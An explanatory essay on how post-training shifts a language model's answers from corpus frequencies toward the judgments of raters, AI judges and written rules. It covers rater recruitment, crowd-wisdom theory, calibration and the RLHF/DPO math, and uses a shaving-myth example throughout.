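# How post-training moves a language model's answers from its training corpus to raters and rules

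## Pre-training, post-training and what makes a crowd reliable

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Developers build one in two phases. In pre-training, an optimizer adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the network is good at predicting a vast body of web pages, books, forum threads, code and other text by very many authors. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training is all later training, and it turns the base model into an assistant. It has far fewer influences than pre-training: paid raters who compare answers, other language models that judge them, and the developer's written rules.

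Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference between a base model and a post-trained one with an unfinished sentence, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, continued with George W. Bush, then added text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave Bush's name and dates in office, then stopped. Both models named the right president, so their answers differ mostly in form. It is harder to tell whether post-training also changes which facts and opinions a model gives, and the answer depends on what the base model's probabilities represent.

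### What a base model learns

The network predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the author wrote. The optimizer changes the weights slightly to lower this loss and repeats this step over the whole corpus.

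The loss ties probabilities to frequencies. Suppose a question occurs 100 times in the corpus, and 60 authors follow it with "yes" and 40 with "no". If the model gives "yes" the probability $p$, its average loss over these cases is

$$-0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at exactly $p = 0.6$, where it comes to 0.67. A model that put 99% on "yes" would have an average loss of 1.85, because the 40 dissenting authors would each cost it so much. Pre-training is in this sense what statisticians call density estimation: as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes it, the base model approximates the distribution of its training text. Corpus aggregation is a convenient name for the result, a set of answer probabilities that combines what many authors wrote.

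The formula has no term for truth, but correct answers may still have an advantage. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, compared with the 50% expected from pure frequency matching. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the advantage disappeared (48.8%). When the false rule outnumbered the truth by 60 to 40, the models ranked the false solution above the true one in 72% of pairs, and at 80 to 20 they did so in 90%. The models were small, the mathematics was mostly synthetic, and the truth did have an advantage over one consistent error that was constructed differently. Still, the result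 is relevant to popular misconceptions, which are consistent errors almost by definition.

### Why this is only roughly a vote

If probabilities follow frequencies, a base model looks rather like a poll of everyone who has written on the question. Several social scientists have drawn that conclusion. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) quotes the view that language models are a "distilled form of crowdsourcing" and can reproduce the diversity of what their many contributors know.

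Pre-training would be an unfair election, because someone who posts every day would get thousands of votes and someone who never writes would get none. Authors also copy one another, so a hundred pages with the same claim may go back to a single source. Whose writing counts most depends on the wording of the question, because the model's probabilities are conditional on the preceding text. A question in the style of a beauty forum tends to draw the continuation a forum member would write, while the same question under a textbook heading tends to draw a specialist's. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, objects on these grounds to the slogan that a model is "the average of the internet". The model learns a whole conditional distribution, including rare patterns, and the prompt and sampling settings determine which part of it a user sees.

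*The One-Word Census* (2026) pooled the answers of 105 models in 96 categories, such as vegetables and mountains. Carrot made up 92% of the 828 vegetable answers, while potato, which is more frequent in writing, appeared only four times. Across categories, the top answer had an average share of 63%, compared with the 12% it would have had if the same answers were drawn in proportion to word frequency. How often an answer appeared did correlate weakly with its word frequency (an average rank correlation of 0.30), but the top answer was also the most frequent word in only 14 categories. Word frequency is a poor proxy for votes, though, because people write "potato" in recipes and seldom in reply to a request to name a vegetable.

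Nguyen, Watts and Whiting compared models with human opinion more closely. They asked 2,046 US residents and 35 models whether they agreed with 4,407 everyday statements and whether most other people would. They treated each model's probability of "yes" as the share of a simulated population that would say yes, then scored each statement by how widely the population agreed on it and how well its members predicted that agreement. The best model's scores resembled the human ones, but their correlation of 0.43 was clearly below the 0.60 between two random halves of the human sample. We cannot attribute this gap to the corpus alone, because all 35 models had already been instruction-tuned, and Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this tuning helps push the probabilities towards 0 and 1.

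### One question through post-training

Many people believe that shaving makes hair grow back thicker. Dermatologists say it doesn't, because the razor doesn't affect the root. The cut hair only feels coarser because its tip is blunt. Suppose a base model is asked whether shaving makes hair grow back thicker, and it answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The developer keeps training the model with the same next-token loss, now on examples of how a good assistant would answer. If these include well-informed replies to health questions, the model probably becomes more likely to answer "no". Even if none of the examples concerns hair, the model learns to write like someone who answers carefully, and such people may be better informed than the corpus's writers as a whole.

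In preference training, raters see two or more answers to the same prompt and mark which is better. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns from the comparisons to score answers, and reinforcement learning then raises the probability of high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from the SFT model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In both methods, a rater who shares the misconception and does not look it up will favor a fluent "yes".

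An AI judge is a language model that makes these comparisons in place of a rater. It costs less, and it may well have learned the dermatologists' answer. But its verdicts come from its own corpus and post-training, so the crowd of authors again influences the result indirectly.

Policy rules are principles the developer writes down, for example that answers on health should follow the scientific consensus. Raters or AI judges then apply them when comparing answers. Such a rule could raise the model's rate of answering "no" from 40% to nearly 100% without any author in the training corpus changing their mind.

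Verifiable rewards replace judgment with an automatic check of correctness, such as a unit test for code or a proof checker for mathematics. The shaving question has no equivalent test. A program could compare the reply with a stored "no", but that would still depend on the judgment of whoever wrote the answer key.

Developers combine and repeat these stages in various orders. The stages that involve training all change the same weights that hold what the model learned from its corpus, which is why Lin rejects the picture of a neutral core with a removable filter on top. The base model wasn't neutral either, because its corpus had biases and omissions. Post-training used to take much less computing than pre-training. Lambert puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million that pre-training took. Post-training's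 share has since grown.

### When a majority deserves trust

Is it a loss when a few people overrule 60% of the authors? That depends on whether such majorities tend to be right, and the classic result on this is Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a choice between two answers, one of them correct, and it has two conditions. The voters must be independent, meaning that one voter's being right makes it no more or less likely that another is. And they must be competent: each has the same probability $p$ of being right, and $p$ exceeds one half. For an odd number of voters $n$, the majority is then right with probability

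$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k},$$

which rises with $n$ and approaches 1.

Siscoe (2022), in *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy*, works through the smallest case, three jurors who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 21.6%, and each of the three ways for exactly two to be right adds 14.4%, so the majority is right with probability 64.8%. The same calculation gives about 75% for 11 jurors and about 98% for 101. The probability rises because of the law of large numbers. As jurors are added, the share of correct votes settles near 60%, which is a majority.

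When each voter is wrong more often than right, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time with 11 voters and about 2% with 101. The imaginary corpus on shaving is in this position, so more authors of the same kind would make its majority more likely to be wrong. When voters are only slightly better than chance, adding more improves the majority slowly. At 51% accuracy, it takes 1,771 voters for the majority to be right more than 80% of the time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*; at 60%, it takes 17.

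A base model that samples answers in proportion to their probabilities does something closer to picking one author at random than to taking a majority vote. If 60% of the authors are right, the model is right 60% of the time, however many authors there are. Only a decoding rule that always takes the most probable answer produces a majority verdict, with the gains and losses that Condorcet described.

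Independence is the more troublesome condition. Secret ballots do not secure it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, because voters who never meet can still share evidence, concepts and sources, and whatever misleads one of them then misleads the others. Stubble feels coarse to everyone. *Odds Law* (2026) puts a number on the cost. If any two votes have correlation $\gamma$, the share of correct votes among $n$ voters varies as much as it would among

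$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. This figure describes how sharply the vote share concentrates, and it does not settle how often the majority is right; different patterns of dependence with the same pairwise correlations can give very different majority accuracies, as *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) points out. The general tendency is clear enough, though. Positive dependence shrinks the advantage of the majority, while negative dependence between groups can increase it even when some voters know little.

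Recent work also casts doubt on the size of the crowd's advantage outside the theorem. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (Siqueira Neto and Fontanari, 2022) examined 15,455 forecasting contests among professional economists. The average of the forecasts was off by about 20%, a forecaster picked at random by about 22%, and the winner of each contest by about 15%. The average beat every participant in only 1.5% of contests. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020), an earlier study of the same survey, found that the crowd did better than most of its members in fewer than 70% of forecasts. In both papers, the researchers suspect that crowd wisdom owes much of its fame to people remembering the successes.

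The squared error of an average guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their variance. If the truth is 100 and two people guess 90 and 120, their average of 105 has a squared error of 25, which is 250 minus 225. Averaging removes the part of the error on which people differ but leaves any error they all share. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, accepts that the advantage over a random forecaster is "often modest" under simple averages, but takes this as a reason to study who is in the crowd and how their judgments are combined. That seems the right lesson here too, since post-training changes, among other things, how the judgments are combined.

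### Confidence that matches accuracy

A crowd's division can be informative even when its majority is wrong. A reader who learns that 40% of authors answer "no" has a reason to check the majority's answer. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The confidence may be the probability the model assigns to its answer or a figure it states in words.

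The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them its confidence is 60% and it gets 30 right, so the gap is zero. On the other 50 its confidence is 90% but it gets only 35 right, which is 70%, so the gap is 20 points. The groups are the same size, so the ECE is the average of 0 and 20, or 10 percentage points.

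A model can have a low ECE without being knowledgeable. One that answered every yes-or-no question by coin toss, at 50% confidence, would score close to zero. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so one confident mistake about shaving doesn't prove a model miscalibrated. Next-token training moves a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the corpus. Those frequencies can serve as reliable confidence estimates where authors are mostly right, but elsewhere they only reflect opinion. Post-training moves the probabilities towards what raters, judges and rules favor, often making calibration somewhat worse. It lets a few raters and rules reweight what many authors wrote, which may correct the 60% who are wrong about shaving but may also suppress the views of a 40% who are right about something else.

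## Who the raters are and what their judgments stand for

The raters behind most well-known assistants are paid workers, whom developers usually reach through data companies. According to Lambert, the developer and the data company first agree on detailed instructions, including what to do in awkward cases. The raters' comparisons of answers then arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the developer expects to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones. A contract for about $500,000 counts as small. Raters mostly compare answers from a recent version of the model in training, because models differ in their habits, which makes judgments of another model's answers less useful.

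Two papers from 2022 describe in unusual detail who the raters were and how developers chose them. The practices they describe are now dated, but anyone who collects preferences still faces the same choices.

### OpenAI's forty contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 people through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own choices. The researchers also graded candidates' replies to delicate prompts and asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

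Once hired, a rater saw a prompt, usually from an OpenAI customer, with four to nine answers. The rater scored each answer from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as harmful advice, and ranked the whole set, with ties allowed. One rater's ranking of nine answers could produce 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers told raters to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, and raters could ask them about hard cases in a shared chat room. The researchers put helpfulness first when raters were producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation.

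To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons. Nobody outvoted anybody on these items, and the dataset contains no trace of where a second rater would have disagreed. Where the researchers did measure agreement, the training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Suppose there are no ties and each rater independently picks the pool's usual choice with probability $q$. Two raters then agree with probability

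$$q^2 + (1-q)^2,$$

and 72.6% agreement corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.84. Each rater would depart from the usual choice about one time in six. The usual choice could of course still be wrong.

OpenAI also hired a second group of raters, who produced no training data and took no screening test. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened raters did. Their comparisons may have been easier, but the figure is no evidence that screening made raters more consistent with one another.

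To test whether other raters would have taught the model something else, the researchers split the training raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of unseen raters with 69.6%, so they had mostly learned preferences that the pool shared. This is weak evidence about other populations, though, because every rater had come through the same two companies and passed the same test. The prompts also gave the raters little reason to disagree. People who disagree about abortion can easily agree on which of two summaries is clearer, and only 1.1% of the prompts for training reward models asked for a moral judgment, while 7.7% asked for opinionated content.

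Nineteen of the raters answered a survey about themselves. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. With so few respondents, 22% is about four people. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model was also learning from the researchers, who wrote the instructions and settled edge cases, and from customers, who chose the prompts. Many of those customers came off a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees.

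### Anthropic's twenty prolific workers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a very different approach at Anthropic. The company recruited experienced US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and added others from Upwork. The researchers read samples of the workers' conversations with the model and kept the people who wrote varied and sophisticated ones, because they guessed that good writers would be good judges. The researchers didn't test whether workers agreed with them.

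A worker chatted with the model and chose between two replies at every turn. For the helpfulness data, the worker picked the better reply, while for the harmlessness data, the worker tried to provoke the model and picked the worse one. The interface recorded how strong each preference was, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight.

The workers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking, although they did not expect workers to verify many facts. On about 320 comparisons, researchers and workers agreed only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. The choices of the largest reward model, which was trained on the workers' choices, matched the researchers' slightly more often than the workers' did. This hints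 at a modest crowd effect, in which training may have averaged out some individual lapses, but Bai and colleagues suspect that this sample of comparisons was poor.

It was a small crowd in any case. Roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data when the researchers made their selection. If $s_i$ is the share of the data that comes from rater $i$, the effective number of raters is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

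Forty raters with equal shares have an effective number of 40. If twenty raters supply 80% of the data in equal shares, each supplies 4%, and their squared shares add up to 0.032. The effective number is then at most 1/0.032, or about 31, however many people supply the remaining 20%. If five of the twenty supply 10% each and the other fifteen 2% each, the maximum falls to about 18.

Correlated judgments lower the number further. If any two raters' judgments have a correlation of 0.1, those 31 raters are equivalent to about 8 independent ones. Shared instructions and a shared national background could both produce such a correlation. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes working conditions as another cause. Raters under sustained strain, perhaps after hours of labeling disturbing material, might begin to favor replies with strong and immediate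 emotional validation. If a whole team shifted in the same direction, averaging its members' judgments would not remove the bias. Nobody has tested this yet. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and much less comes from ranking model answers.

### Newer datasets

Little is publicly known about commercial rater pools, despite their importance. Lambert counts the collection of preference data among the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and a description of how its developer collected them. The largest recent human preference datasets released with models are from NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. We don't know how developers of the latest models divide the work between human raters and AI judges. The two pools from 2022 are therefore useful examples of method, but we cannot assume that today's workforces resemble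 them in size, location or expertise.

Research datasets have moved towards more people and more judgments per item. Hannah Kirk and colleagues released PRISM in 2024 to collect more representative and individual feedback. It has about 1,400 raters, whose consistency later researchers could test. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) went furthest in having people judge the same items. Its 100 raters, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100.

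This design shows disagreement that a single label per item would hide. Ratings varied more for prompts of moderate to high harm, such as one asking which objects academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. A single rating for that prompt would depend heavily on which rater happened to give it.

### Extending, informing or deciding

Whether Anthropic's 63% agreement was a failure depends on what the raters were for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for raters, which developers often leave unstated. In the extension role, raters apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide. In the evidence role, they provide information about a fact, or about what a community believes or prefers. In the authority role, they decide on behalf of the public, and their decision counts because of whom they represent.

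The roles come apart when a developer thinks the raters have made a mistake. A developer whose raters merely extend its judgment can overrule them without a second thought. If they provide evidence, the developer has a reason to reconsider its own belief. If they have authority, the developer has a reason to comply even while it remains unconvinced. Coyne derives different ways of running a project from this:

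| Role of the raters | Whom to recruit | How to check their work | How to combine judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgment | People likely to choose as the developer would | Agreement with the developer's labels and with each other | A yes-or-no verdict; disagreement is noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement with each other | A yes-or-no verdict is usually enough |
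| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Avoid both agreement tests | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Avoid both agreement tests | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

Suppose 60 of 100 raters call an answer offensive. If the developer wants to know what the community thinks, the finding is the 60% figure, and labeling the answer "offensive" discards the views of the other 40 people. If the raters have the authority to decide, the majority may settle the matter, but someone then has to defend majority rule as fair, which is easier when the losing side has a chance of winning on other questions. If the question is factual, relying on the majority verdict depends on Condorcet's argument, which assumes that each rater is more likely to be right than wrong and that the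 raters judge independently.

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension and Anthropic's project as evidence. InstructGPT counts as extension because Ouyang and colleagues say they were aligning the model to their own preferences. This distinction helps explain how the two groups screened raters. OpenAI had reason to reject people who disagreed with its researchers, but such a test would have filtered out the independent judgment Anthropic was hoping for. Low agreement still makes judgments less useful as evidence on factual questions, because raters who track the same fact should tend to agree. On questions of taste, 63% agreement may be the most one can expect.

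Combining the roles often fails. Raters cannot represent the public if the developer picks people who share its views and corrects them when they disagree. Extension and evidence also usually conflict, because raters who try to match both the developer's opinion and the truth will do neither reliably. They don't conflict when the developer only wants raters to find the truth, in which case it should recruit them for their knowledge of the subject. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. A jury's verdict, for example, may deserve respect both because juries are often right and because jurors are randomly selected citizens.

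The records from 2022 show some of this confusion. OpenAI told its raters to ensure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne objects that a rater could read this as a request for company policy, the community's standards or a personal opinion, and suspects that such vagueness partly explains low agreement between raters. The fuller instructions for OpenAI's final evaluation support the objection. In borderline cases, raters were told to choose the output they would rather get from a customer assistant, which calls for their own taste in a process that otherwise reproduces the researchers' judgment. Coyne's example from Anthropic, a Slack channel where discussion of hard cases supposedly diluted the workers' judgment, is less convincing. Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to make sure that pay was fair and to hear about problems.

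A developer can also tell the public that its raters have one role while using them in another. If it credits a decision to the public or independent experts, but has selected and corrected those people to match its own views, it appears to share responsibility that it has kept. Coyne likens this to what Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call "agency laundering".

Coyne proposes splitting the work by type of question. The developer can decide by taste whether an assistant sounds excited or neutral. Knowledgeable raters should judge a medication dose, and a poll of the community can establish what people find offensive. A representative body should decide whether the model takes a stance on a political controversy. This would cost more than a single process, and Coyne leaves open how much each kind of judgment should count when an answer involves several. The proposal also requires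 several raters per item wherever percentages matter, and most items in OpenAI's dataset did not have them.

### Whose perspectives count

González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, draw on the philosophy of science to argue for a wider pool of raters. People in different social positions notice different things, and the blind spots of one view often become visible only when it is compared with another. The paper gives the example of primatology, where explanations emphasized how males shaped social hierarchies until more women entered the field and drew attention to what the females were doing. By the same reasoning, a pool of young graduates may share assumptions that none of them would think to question.

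The argument is about accuracy as well as fairness, and the two may call for different pools of raters. Coyne distinguishes a diverse pool, which contains a wide range of relevant differences, from a representative one, which contains them in the same proportions as the population. A developer needs a diverse pool to discover how an answer might harm people, because someone from a small group may recognize a harm that everyone else misses. It needs a representative pool to measure public opinion. If raters only extend the developer's judgment, it needs neither, and we should expect the raters to resemble its staff.

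Demographic quotas may achieve less than expected. In PluriHarms, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. But measured demographic and psychological traits together accounted for only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% once Li and colleagues let the traits interact. The content of the prompts accounted for about 27%. Traits could not have explained most of the variance, since the prompts ranged from innocent to dangerous. Still, two people who give the same answers on a recruitment form can evidently disagree a great deal. A demographically balanced pool with one rater per item would still record only one side of such disagreements.

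A wider pool of raters also needs a way to combine judgments without averaging out minority views. González Barman and colleagues suggest asking some raters to judge deliberately from a liberal position and others from a conservative one, so that each side checks the other. Ouyang and colleagues raise the possibility of giving minority raters extra weight when a text mainly affects their group. Both ideas require a developer to decide which differences matter, and it seems hardly possible to assemble a pool that matches the whole world on all of them. Feedback buttons inside a chatbot reach far more people than any rating contract, but the people who press them select themselves.

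Pluralists must also decide whom to leave out. González Barman and colleagues do not want sexist or racist values to guide the instructions, and propose the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an outer limit. They would have a diverse panel write the instructions and judge whether an unusual rater is mistaken or has values that nobody had considered. But someone has to choose the panel, so the question of whose perspectives count remains open.

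### Ratings without a preference behind them

The argument so far assumes that raters have preferences that a comparison can record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *Position*, based on decades of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Some respondents have no opinion and answer out of politeness. Others make up an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so a small change in the question's wording can alter it.

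Both seem to happen among raters. One PRISM participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a rater's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points, and attributed 25 of them to the rater having no real preference. All 44 cases were already inconsistent, so they don't show how common the problem is.

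PluriHarms identifies three pairs of prompts as the same request in different words. A rater's scores for the two prompts in a pair were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases. The rate was 24% for a pair about defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems, but only 5% for a pair about Goldman Sachs. However, a careful rater might see a difference in danger between the reactor prompts, because one asked how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms and the other asked how to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown.

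In their best-known result, removing the less consistent half of the raters flipped the majority verdict of "harmful" or "not harmful" for 18.6% of prompts, according to the paper. They measured each rater's consistency by comparing the variance of the ratings within a theme, such as child harm or privacy, with the variance of random sets of the same person's ratings. A lower ratio meant greater consistency. The more consistent half scored prompts about 13 points higher on average, so inconsistency was linked to leniency and did not cancel out across raters.

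That percentage is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, where the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 points as the threshold for harm. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The 17 prompts are 11.3% of the 150, and the two counts together are 18.7%. Unless the simulation left out many prompts, the headline percentage seems to add two separate comparisons, and removing inconsistent raters changes about one verdict in nine. Even this is probably more than ordinary data would show, because Li and colleagues drew 64% of their prompts from the middle of the harm scale, where verdicts change most easily.

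A more serious problem is that the consistency measure can penalize careful judgment. Suppose one rater gives 90 to every prompt that mentions children, while another gives 10 to a parent's question about school records and 95 to a request for help with grooming. The second rater judges more carefully but looks less consistent, because their scores vary more within the theme. Raters like the second would also give lower scores on average, which could explain part of the 13-point gap. The study shows that the choice of raters can change verdicts on borderline prompts, but it doesn't establish that the consistent half gave better evidence.

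A more direct measure would still not justify using the same filter for raters in every role. Someone who always answers that shaving thickens hair is consistent but wrong, so their answers are no use as evidence about hair. When raters have authority, removing those who waver takes away their vote, as if an election excluded people who had changed their minds. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether filtering improves a trained reward model. Their cheapest proposal is to show raters some items twice. Repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each would add $250 to a bill of $5,000, and the developer would learn how often its raters contradict themselves.

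## How rater comparisons reweight the model's answers

Each comparison records only that one rater thought one answer better than another. Preference training turns many thousands of these records into new answer probabilities. For the shaving question, a reference model (the model that preference training starts from) might give the popular "yes" 70% of the time and the dermatologists' "no" 30%. With only two answers, we can work out by hand how many of the raters have to prefer "no" before the trained model mostly gives it.

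### From comparisons to scores

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer $y$ a score $r(y)$ and converts the scores of two answers into the probability that a rater prefers the first:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+e^{r(y')}}.$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%.

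The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns the score. Its loss on each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's actual choice. Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefers the expert answer, and the network scores that answer higher by $d$. The average loss is

$$-p\ln\sigma(d) - (1-p)\ln\sigma(-d), \qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

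This loss has the same form as the next-token loss in pre-training, so it is lowest where the predicted probability equals the observed share, $\sigma(d)=p$. The score gap is then $d=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If 60% of raters prefer the expert answer, the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. At this stage, anyone could still work out from the scores that 40% of the raters disagreed.

### From scores to probabilities

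Given these scores, reinforcement learning looks for the distribution of answers $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the model's answers. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$ over those answers. It is zero if the model has not moved from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. The penalty is needed because training on the score alone leads the model to odd answers that the reward model overrates. It also protects the minority to some extent. Without it, a 51% majority would be enough to make the model give the majority's answer every time, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*.

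For two answers, let $q$ be the trained model's probability of the expert answer and $q_0$ the reference model's. Apart from a constant, the objective is

$$q\,d-\beta\left[q\ln\frac{q}{q_0}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}\right].$$

Its derivative with respect to $q$ is zero where

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\ln\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}+\frac{d}{\beta}.$$

Putting in the reward model's $d=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and removing the logarithms gives

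$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\times\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives an equivalent formula, which also holds for DPO because DPO has the same optimum. The formula raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. The paper gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range of β, so the exponent is usually between 10 and 100.

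In the shaving example, the reference odds of the expert answer are 3 to 7. If 60% of raters prefer it and β is 0.1, training multiplies these odds by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and the trained model gives the expert answer 96% of the time. The table shows the results for other shares and values of β.

| Raters who prefer the expert answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 26% | 5% | under 0.1% |
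| 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 52% | 32% | 49% | over 99.9% |
| 55% | 34% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 39% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, 70% of the raters must prefer the other answer to cancel the corpus's 70:30 lead, but at β = 0.1, about 52% is enough. If the raters split evenly, training doesn't change the model's odds at any β. With a small β, preference training therefore resembles a majority vote among the raters, except that the answer more common in the corpus wins close votes.

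The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so two projects that both report β = 0.1 may be reweighting their models' answers by quite different amounts. The table assumes rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale.

### The luck of the draw

Suppose 55% of a large population would prefer the expert answer. If everyone voted, the trained model would give that answer 76% of the time at β = 0.1. But in a random pool of 21 raters, there is about a 32% chance that the majority prefers the popular answer. That chance falls to about 16% with 101 raters and to less than 0.1% with 1,001.

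In the small pool, two raters changing their minds can turn a model that usually repeats the misconception into one that usually corrects it. If 10 of the 21 raters prefer the expert answer, the model ends up giving it 14% of the time. With 11 the figure is 53%, and with 12 it is 88%.

This is only an illustration, because developers rarely have 21 judgments of one question, and most of InstructGPT's comparisons had just one. If the reward model fit that one judgment exactly, $p$ would be 100% and the best score gap infinite. But the same network scores every answer, so training pushes it toward patterns that hold across prompts. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, then used it to score answers to some 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. Its score for an answer about shaving would depend on how raters had treated similar answers elsewhere, such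 as ones that politely contradict a common belief. Pooling judgments this way makes the score depend less on which rater saw the shaving question, but it doesn't correct for tastes that all the raters share, and those tastes then influence thousands of questions.

### When the reference model outweighs the raters

In the β = 1 column, the model gives the expert answer only 39% of the time, even though 60% of raters prefer it, because the formula multiplies the raters' odds by the corpus's. The model would match the raters' split only if β were 1 and the reference model favored neither answer. Xiao and colleagues call this mismatch an algorithmic bias, and it remains even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly.

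Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse." If the reference model gives the popular answer 999 times in 1,000 and the expert answer once, a 60% majority for the expert answer raises its share to only about 5% at β = 0.1. If the reference model never gives the expert answer, the trained model won't either, however large the majority. Xiao and colleagues worry about minority views disappearing, but the answer most raters prefer may disappear this way too.

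They found signs of this in Llama-2-7B, an older open model from Meta. They generated two answers to each prompt and compared the probabilities. The reference model very often put nearly all the weight on one of the two, while the reward model's preferences were more moderate. They tentatively attribute this to length, because an answer's probability is a product over its tokens, which usually makes a long answer far less probable than a short one. If so, the measurement reflects wording more than opinion. A "no" in 80 words can be vastly less probable than a "no" in 20, and the model's overall probability of saying "no" is the sum over all its wordings.

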